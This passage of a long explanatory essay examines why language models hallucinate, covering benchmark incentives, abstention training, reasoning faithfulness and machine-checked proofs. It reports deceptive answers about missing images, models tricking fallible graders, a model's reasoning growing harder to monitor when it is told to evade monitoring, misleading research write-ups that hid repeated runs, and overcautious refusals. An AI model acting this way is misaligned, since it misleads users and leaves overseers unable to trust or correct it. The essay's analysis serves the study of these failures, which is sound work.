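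The evidence best supports the view that models have limited self-knowledge. They can detect whether a name is familiar and whether they are retrieving any information, and some can also predict their own accuracy better than is possible from the question alone. Ferrando and colleagues similarly caution that a model's awareness of which names it knows need not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. If a model acted on even a crude signal of familiarity, it could avoid giving a false answer about a stranger's birthday. That signal is much less useful for an obscure fact about a famous person, because the model may recognize the name but still lack the fact.

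### From small models to the largest

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and the evidence on size is mixed. Calibration improved with size in the 2022 study, and Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally had a more informative margin. Their classifier improved decisions by an average of 6.3 points in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. But the effects of the name features were weaker in Gemma's 9-billion version than in its 2-billion version, and Kazei's measure of internal signals was almost the same in Qwen's 1.7-billion and 4-billion models. Nguyen and colleagues also cite large evaluations in which leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently solved the problem.

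Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token of the reply, and Kazei turned off Qwen's reasoning trace. A model that writes a long trace has many more chances to recall the fact or notice that it can't, so its decision may not depend on a single moment. Outsiders can't easily check this in the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the parameters. The model closest to these with a published account of the mechanism is Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

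The behaviour of the leading models fits Kazei's suggestion that training determines the default. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are both among the most capable models, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain why Fable's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is so much higher than Gemini's.

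## Why later training and tests reward guessing, and what reduces it

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know". Pretraining explains why a base model would make a plausible guess, but these chatbots had also been through post-training, which is supposed to correct this. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to tests. Developers use test scores to choose between models, and most scoring systems treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

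### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a grader gives every possible response either 1 point or 0, always gives abstentions 0, and gives 1 point to at least one response. The test-taker doesn't know which responses are correct. But at least one is, so the probabilities that each is correct must add up to at least 1, and at least one response must have a probability above zero. A response's expected score is its probability of being correct, so giving a response with a probability above zero earns more on average than abstaining.

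Guessing a stranger's birthday gains a model only about 1/365 of a point per question on average. But over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it ranks above a model that declines them all.

The proof doesn't cover tests whose answer key includes "I don't know". One such test measures social bias with questions such as who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, in which a repair to a computer program either passes its tests or fails.

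The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance. Automated graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

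Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and scoring has since begun to change. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, as the AA-Omniscience benchmark does.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose to put the penalty in the question itself, where the model can read it, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding more special tests for hallucination. The question states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

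L = t / (1 − t)

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L points, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring it would expect 0.6 points and should guess. (The first version of the paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at 70% confidence.)

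One test used SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions and a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
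| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank each of these models lower for using it. Deducting a little over half a point per wrong answer would reverse that for all four.

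Stating the penalty in the question also changed the models' behaviour with no further training. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score without the method from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust nearly enough to larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

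When the instructions set no penalty and told models to guess, Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They report that this version also helped, but that is weaker evidence for the original method.

### What post-training does to confidence

GPT-4 is the classic example of post-training harming calibration, because its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning. The histograms showing this, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, date from 2023 and concern multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot invents facts.

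They do fit what a right-or-wrong reward would be expected to do. Suppose a model's information makes A 60% likely and B 40% likely. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model outputs A with probability 0.6. If training instead pays 1 point for a correct answer, and the model outputs A with probability q, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, where the trained model always answers A and is right 60% of the time, instead of the 52% it would manage by sampling. But its output no longer shows the 40% chance that it is wrong. In practice, developers usually also penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, so the effect is weaker. Information about this uncertainty may also remain inside the network, where probes can sometimes find it.

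OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes much the same problem in the company's own models, which may learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, even when their reasoning traces show uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

Fine-tuning on example answers carries a different risk, which Gekhman and colleagues investigated in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning on information new to the model can lower the hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rises.

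A plausible reason for the rise in hallucination is that the examples can teach the model to guess as well as teach it facts. If a trainer writes a correct birthday for somebody the model has never encountered, the model can lower its loss by memorising the date, but also by learning to produce a date for any unfamiliar name. Stopping training early would limit this guessing, and so would choosing examples according to what the model already knows. Llama 3's developers chose examples this way when they trained it to abstain.

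### Questions about missing images

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, after removing every image so that the questions could not be answered. By OpenAI's classification, its reasoning model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, typically by answering as if it could see the chart. The rate for gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025, was 9%.

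During training, OpenAI had given the new model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, a browsing tool returned only error codes, or the user's request referred to something that OpenAI had deleted.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
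| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstentions where abstaining was right (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers designed, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and performance on it improved by only nine percentage points. The training clearly worked in the situations it covered but helped much less in others.

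Not all of the improvement lasted. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. On closer inspection, some of the prompts had strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the format when it should have abstained. GPT-5.4 has a similar weakness on health questions. It asks for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and does worse when the user may have left something out, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

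Image benchmarks can reward models for making up what an image shows. The Decoder describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered visual questions without the images. When nobody mentioned that the images were missing, the model answered as though it had them, and it scored higher than when the researchers told it to guess. A developer comparing those scores would have a reason to prefer a model that pretends to see the images.

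### Training models to abstain

The direct remedy is to change the reward during training. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) reports that a three-way reward of this kind, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2025, reduced hallucination by 19.1%. This is better evidence for the incentive account than the survey of benchmarks, because researchers changed the incentive and observed a change in behaviour.

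Rewarding abstention also makes models refuse questions that they could have answered. *KARL* (2026) concludes that methods like Wei's reduce hallucination but still lower overall accuracy and make models refuse too often. The size of the reward matters a good deal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

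*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search the web, sets the reward for refusing according to the model's estimated chance of success on each question, instead of keeping it fixed. In the basic version, the reward for refusing is 1 minus that chance. If the model would succeed 70% of the time, the reward is 0.3 for refusing and 0.7 on average for answering, so answering is better. At 20%, refusing is better, with a reward of 0.8 compared with an average of 0.2 for answering.

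A model could learn to give up on hard questions before it has learned to solve them. The method therefore keeps the estimated chance at or above a small minimum, such as 5%. It also adjusts the reward for refusing with a penalty, calculated over a whole batch of questions, to stop the model from responding the same way to every question, for example by always refusing.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA without web access show how much abstention can vary within one family of models. "Wrong" means the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

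| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The smaller model was two percentage points less accurate than its predecessor but made about a third as many errors. The larger model had been trained on impossible tasks and had learned to report when an image was missing, but it seldom reported that it lacked a fact. It answered 95% of the questions and got 40% of the full set wrong.

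Declining a question is a loss only if the model would have answered it correctly. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with the small GPT-5 model, it declined 63.2% of the questions. When they told it to guess, right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so most of the abstentions had been sensible. Claude Opus 4.5 was overcautious by comparison. It declined about a third of the questions, and when told to guess, it raised its share of right answers from 37% to 46%. It could apparently have answered more than a quarter of the declined questions correctly.

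### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also give a confidence level with its answer. Training can encourage accurate confidence levels with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is 70%, a stated confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a stated confidence of 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty, whatever that chance is.

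ConfClip, a related 2025 method that *KARL* describes, rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. But when such methods don't give the model an explicit option to abstain, it often continues to hallucinate.

If a model gives every answer with a confidence score, no answerable question goes unanswered, but readers have to decide what to do with the doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%. Those answers would be harmless to a careful reader, but many people ignore such warnings.

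### Documents and web search

Retrieval finds relevant documents, either in a fixed collection or on the web, and puts them in the model's prompt. It is the only one of these remedies that can supply a fact the model lacks, and so replace a justified "I don't know" with a right answer.

The benefit of internet access is clearest for references and recent events. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, quoting a news report in *Nature*, says that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Browsing makes less difference for well-documented people and places. OpenAI reports that on LongFact, 0.8% of GPT-5's claims were wrong with browsing and 1.4% without.

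OpenAI reports hallucination rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events, but the same model with web search averaged 38% on HalluHard's more obscure subjects. OpenAI's prompts resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so both figures are probably fair for the questions they cover. Users can reasonably rely on search more for a question about last week's budget than for the findings of a little-known paper.

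Search does not remove the incentive to guess. The proof about right-or-wrong scoring holds for a model with any tools, and Kalai and colleagues note that such scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing conclusive. *To Answer or to Abstain* starts from the same problem, that a right-or-wrong reward does not teach a search model when to stop and say that it has failed. The result for o3 with broken browsing tools shows what can happen then. Retrieved pages can also be wrong, as the preprints about the invented disease were.

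### Longer reasoning

A reasoning trace can help a model recall a stored fact, but it can't supply a missing one. A longer trace may make the model more likely to indicate that a fact is missing, but this seems to depend on the reward used in training.

OpenAI's models show that more reasoning doesn't reliably mean fewer hallucinations. On LongFact without browsing, o3 got 7.9% of its claims wrong, while GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, got 1.1% wrong. In the GPT-5 generation, however, reasoning and low error rates went together. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on, OpenAI found that the share of false claims was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. (The automated grader agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time, though when OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader.) These models differ in many ways besides the length of their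 traces, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also contain doubts that its final answer leaves out. OpenAI ran automated monitors over GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning traces in real traffic and classed 1.6% of its responses as deceptive. One category of deception was a final answer more confident than the reasoning behind it. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, but it doesn't directly make the model refuse more questions.

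### Would new scoring be enough?

The main practical objection to the incentive account is that users may not want a chatbot that declines to answer when unsure, which the new scores would reward. A chatbot that declines a third of their questions may lose them to a rival that guesses. Readers' judgement offers limited protection, since eloquence made up for wrong answers in the Radboud experiment. A company that trains on such ratings, or tracks which product people keep using, has a reason to favour guessing whether or not benchmarks reward it.

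Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to abstain properly on tests with a stated penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation. A developer could set the threshold in a conversation's hidden instructions, and make it higher for medical questions than for trivia. But someone would still have to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, which stated penalties were meant to avoid.

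Scoring is also probably not the main thing holding developers back. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the model it replaced, so a company can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that scores influence which models and methods developers adopt. They have not tested this on developers' actual decisions, and their experiment shows only which method a leaderboard would favour.

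Better scoring also can't give a model a new way to detect its errors. The four models that scored below zero were told about the penalty and still answered too often. Inside the network, some errors look just like successful recall, so the model may have no way to tell that it should abstain. A penalty gives developers a reason to look for a better way to detect errors, but they may not find one.

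The proposal works best for questions with one short answer. In writing a biography, a model might consider thirty claims, and should state twenty-five, hedge three and leave out two. Marking the whole biography "right", "wrong" or "I don't know" can't reflect those differences. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess". Language models would probably have to grade such answers at scale, and they already give full marks to some bluffs.

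## How model output differs from formal reasoning

Automated graders can mark a confident wrong answer as correct because most subjects, unlike logic and mathematics, have no fixed rules for deriving one sentence from another. The second step of the popular claim is that language models don't reason by the rules of logic and mathematics.

Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions by rules that guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. The argument "All mammals breathe air, and whales are mammals, so whales breathe air" is valid, and it stays valid whatever nouns replace "mammals" and "whales". The argument "All mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" isn't valid, even though all three statements are true. If "lizards" replaces "whales", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

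A right answer is weak evidence of formal reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't rule it out, since valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. The claim that models lack formal reasoning combines three separate questions: whether a model can reach correct conclusions, whether it reaches them by valid steps, and whether anything ensures that the steps are valid.

When a model works alone, nothing guarantees that its reasoning is valid. Training can make an invalid step in a reasoning trace very unlikely, but the software that draws each token doesn't check for validity. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't guarantee validity either, since a trace with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one. A trace can still be valid from start to finish.

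### Counting letters with and without a trace

In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out first.

A model that answers at once must have learned the spelling of tokens such as EEP in training. It must then recall each token's spelling and count the Ds in a single pass through the network. Once R1 has written the letters down, it only has to compare them with D one at a time.

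That method works for any word, but any mistake in its input carries over to the result. R1's spelling left out an E, so the method would have given three Es instead of four.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and how it explains its adding

Writing out the letters was part of how R1 reached its answer. But a model's explanation of an answer it has already given may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Anthropic found a clear case of this by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing intermediate steps.

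To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One is a rough estimate, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

If the sum lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it has to be 95, so this inference is valid. But the range is an estimate, and no rule guarantees that it contains the true sum. The schoolbook method doesn't rely on an estimate and works for numbers of any length.

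When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method correctly gives 95, but the model didn't use it. The explanation was false but plausible and presented as fact, so it counts as a hallucination about the model itself. Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without such examples.

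The last-digit feature was quite general. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number is the year minus 1,959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't help with a list of references. Haiku had learned arithmetic it could apply to different subjects, which is part of what formal reasoning requires.

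### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model may not derive its answer from its reasoning trace, even when the trace comes first. In one of three cases Anthropic compared, the trace did match the computation. Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and features for the square root of 64 were active at the step where the trace used it.

The researchers then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't easily calculate. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign that it had calculated anything, although their method could have missed a calculation.

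In the third case, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians, it is about 0.755). The tracing showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 of the next step. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to lead to the new one. In the square-root problem, Haiku kept to the correct root whatever they suggested.

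In the third trace, the model worked backward from its conclusion to a premise that would produce it. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the one before would find little wrong, because 0.8 times 5 is 4.

These are artificial examples from a small 2024 model, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Invented calculators are probably rarer now. OpenAI reports that in one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI says this is partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, so less of its work is visible.

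### Two papers from Apple and the replies

The best-known evidence that models only imitate reasoning is *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), a paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Someone who has mastered the arithmetic should do equally well on every version, but the models' scores varied from version to version, were mostly lower than on the original problems, and dropped further when the researchers made the problems longer.

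Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on math problems with an added remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. The researchers concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

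Chance accounts for much of the variation between versions. If a model has a fixed 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. So a spread of 10 or 15 points doesn't show that the model is sensitive to names and numbers. The models' subtraction of the small kiwis is harder to explain away. School problems rarely include useless information, which may be why models tried to use it, but nothing in the question justifies subtracting the small kiwis.

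*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles and did better than ordinary models on medium ones, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to zero. Near that point their reasoning traces also became shorter, although they had room to write more. Including a correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

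Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He objected that the models had to list every move, and 13 disks take 8,191 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the list alone would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. He also objected that models got no marks for failing to solve unsolvable versions of a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

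*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the experiments and found that both sides were partly right. When the researchers used only river puzzles that had solutions, models solved very large ones, with more than 100 pairs. But in the Tower of Hanoi, models still had difficulty at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, far fewer than the output limit allows.

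Occasional errors could produce much of this collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. The model would seem to have suddenly lost the ability, even though its reliability per move had not changed. This doesn't explain the shorter traces, but it fits the finding that supplying the procedure didn't help, since the model's problem would be carrying it out.

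Asking for a program changes the task, because the model only has to state the procedure once and an ordinary computer then carries it out without error. The model may have recalled the Tower of Hanoi program, since it appears in many textbooks. Still, the replies greatly weaken the claim that these models could not reason, though they do little to weaken the more modest claim that nothing kept their reasoning on track.

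### Mathematics in late 2026

We can no longer learn much about the best models from grade-school problems. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scores 98%, while OpenAI lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 186 apart. The previous record was 240, and the one before that, 246, had stood for more than a decade.

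Even these problems may resemble something in the training text. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of reasoning on new problems, because it puts models into unfamiliar environments and they have to discover how these work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote down the mechanics of these environments as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on the software around it: it scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. As in the Apple dispute, a low score may partly reflect the conditions of the test.

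New theorems are stronger evidence than test scores, because a proof consists of its steps. Several now come with a version for Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. (The title is a joke about the nickname.)

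The same month, a research system at Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete Lean version of the proof. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value lies between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies enough, some single variable has a substantial influence on it. It follows that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

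Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in 2019 about an earlier attempt to prove it. He recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the attempt was fallacious. Mathematicians working without a proof assistant have no guarantee that their proofs are correct either.

### How the proof about matrix multiplication was checked

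Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the obvious method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be divided into blocks within blocks and his method used at every level, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 7 rather than 8. The total work then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

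Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024, decades of work had brought the best known upper bound down to about 2.371.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, and several mathematicians soon proved the same result in their own ways. On 24 November, OpenAI released another machine-generated proof, which shows that ω can't be lower. Doubling n therefore increases the work of the best possible methods about 4.76 times.

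Anyone can test a faster method for multiplying matrices by running it, but no number of examples could establish the November result, because it concerns every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the argument assumes a faster method exists and derives a contradiction. Such a method could be used to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different. Repeated shrinking would eventually make the network smaller than a separate lower bound allows.

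The model's answer, that ω is greater than 2, contradicted the prevailing opinion, so the model did not get it by repeating what experts usually write. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports that colleagues had often said with extreme confidence that ω was 2, and recalls expecting any proof that it was higher to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

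#### What Lean checked

An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's own language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. An author can cheat by marking a gap with the word "sorry" or by adding a convenient assumption as a new axiom. A tool called Comparator guards against this by checking that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem from Lean's three standard axioms.

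The table shows how much of the paper the formal proof covers. A "field" is a number system, such as the fractions, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

| Result | How it was established |
|---|---|
| Over every field, ω is 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply | Proved in Lean |
| The same result when programs may also divide | Proved in the paper; by a theorem of Strassen's from 1973, division makes no difference to ω over infinite fields |
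| For every n from 2 up, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary | Proved in the paper only |
| Networks of the special kind must be large to detect a repeated word | Proved in Lean |
| Ordinary circuits of yes-or-no switches must also be large | Proved in the paper; outsiders later wrote a Lean version |

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself, an outside website that audits proofs, rebuilt the 257,771-line Lean proof and ran it through two separately written checkers. Both accepted it, and the audit found no gaps or extra axioms.

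#### What people had to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to read the definitions to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. There are far fewer definitions than lines of proof, and Maier found that the file containing them was short and readable. It specifies which operations a program may use, how much computation each one uses, and what counts as a correct result.

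Small choices in such a file can matter. The definition requires a program's output to match the matrix product as a formula, not just in its values. The two requirements are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but in the smallest field, which contains only 0 and 1, x² and x are different formulas that always have the same value. Matching the formula is the usual requirement in this branch of mathematics, but a person who knows the subject has to confirm that.

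A badly chosen definition can also make a theorem trivially true. "Every circuit that detects repeated words must be large" would be true if the definition accidentally ruled out all such circuits, because there would be no counterexamples. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself constructed a circuit for every word length and proved in Lean that each one works.

A proof can also pass Lean's check without anyone understanding it. OpenAI's October release contained 372 results, including a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A day later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that, apparently, almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years working towards a proof of the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read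 without help from an AI. This doesn't make the theorem less certain, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and the Lean file is of little use for that.

Checking proofs in Lean matters because the models that wrote correct proofs of famous conjectures can also write an invalid step and continue. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, after someone found a sign error.

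### From unreliable steps to a guarantee

A proof checker such as Lean can turn a model that is usually wrong into a system whose accepted answers are always valid. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Without a checker, a reader would have to find perhaps five correct proofs among hundreds of wrong ones, which would make the attempts nearly useless. Lean does this sorting automatically. The method works only if the model has a real chance of success, which no model has on problems too hard for any practical program.

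Language models are capable of formal reasoning. They reach correct conclusions in some of the hardest mathematics, through steps that a proof assistant has accepted one by one. However, the steps are guaranteed to be valid only when the model is combined with the proof assistant. Without it, the model still produces valid steps very often, but sometimes produces an invalid one in the same confident style.

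This partly explains errors in long calculations and legal arguments, where one bad step can invalidate everything after it. It does little to explain invented birthdays or references, since the correct ones can't be deduced. It also does little to explain the advice to walk to the car wash, where the model's answer leaves out the obvious premise that the car has to be there.

### Research reports without a checker

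Most work can't be checked by a system like Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of how models behave in such a setting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a new method of post-training. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

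Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after equal amounts of time and left out the improvements that didn't count. Fable's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had run almost the same training many times, and with enough runs a useless method can look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the methods in detail, even though the methods had little effect, and both barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on.

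Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups misled by omission, without saying anything directly untrue. The models' own records show that they had the relevant information, so the usual account of hallucination, in which a model lacks a fact and fills the gap, fits badly. Both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

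The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof with a missing step, but no similar check rejected a report with a missing fact, so the researchers had to go through every result themselves. The models had a numerical score to improve, but a score is a much weaker check than a proof because luck can raise it.

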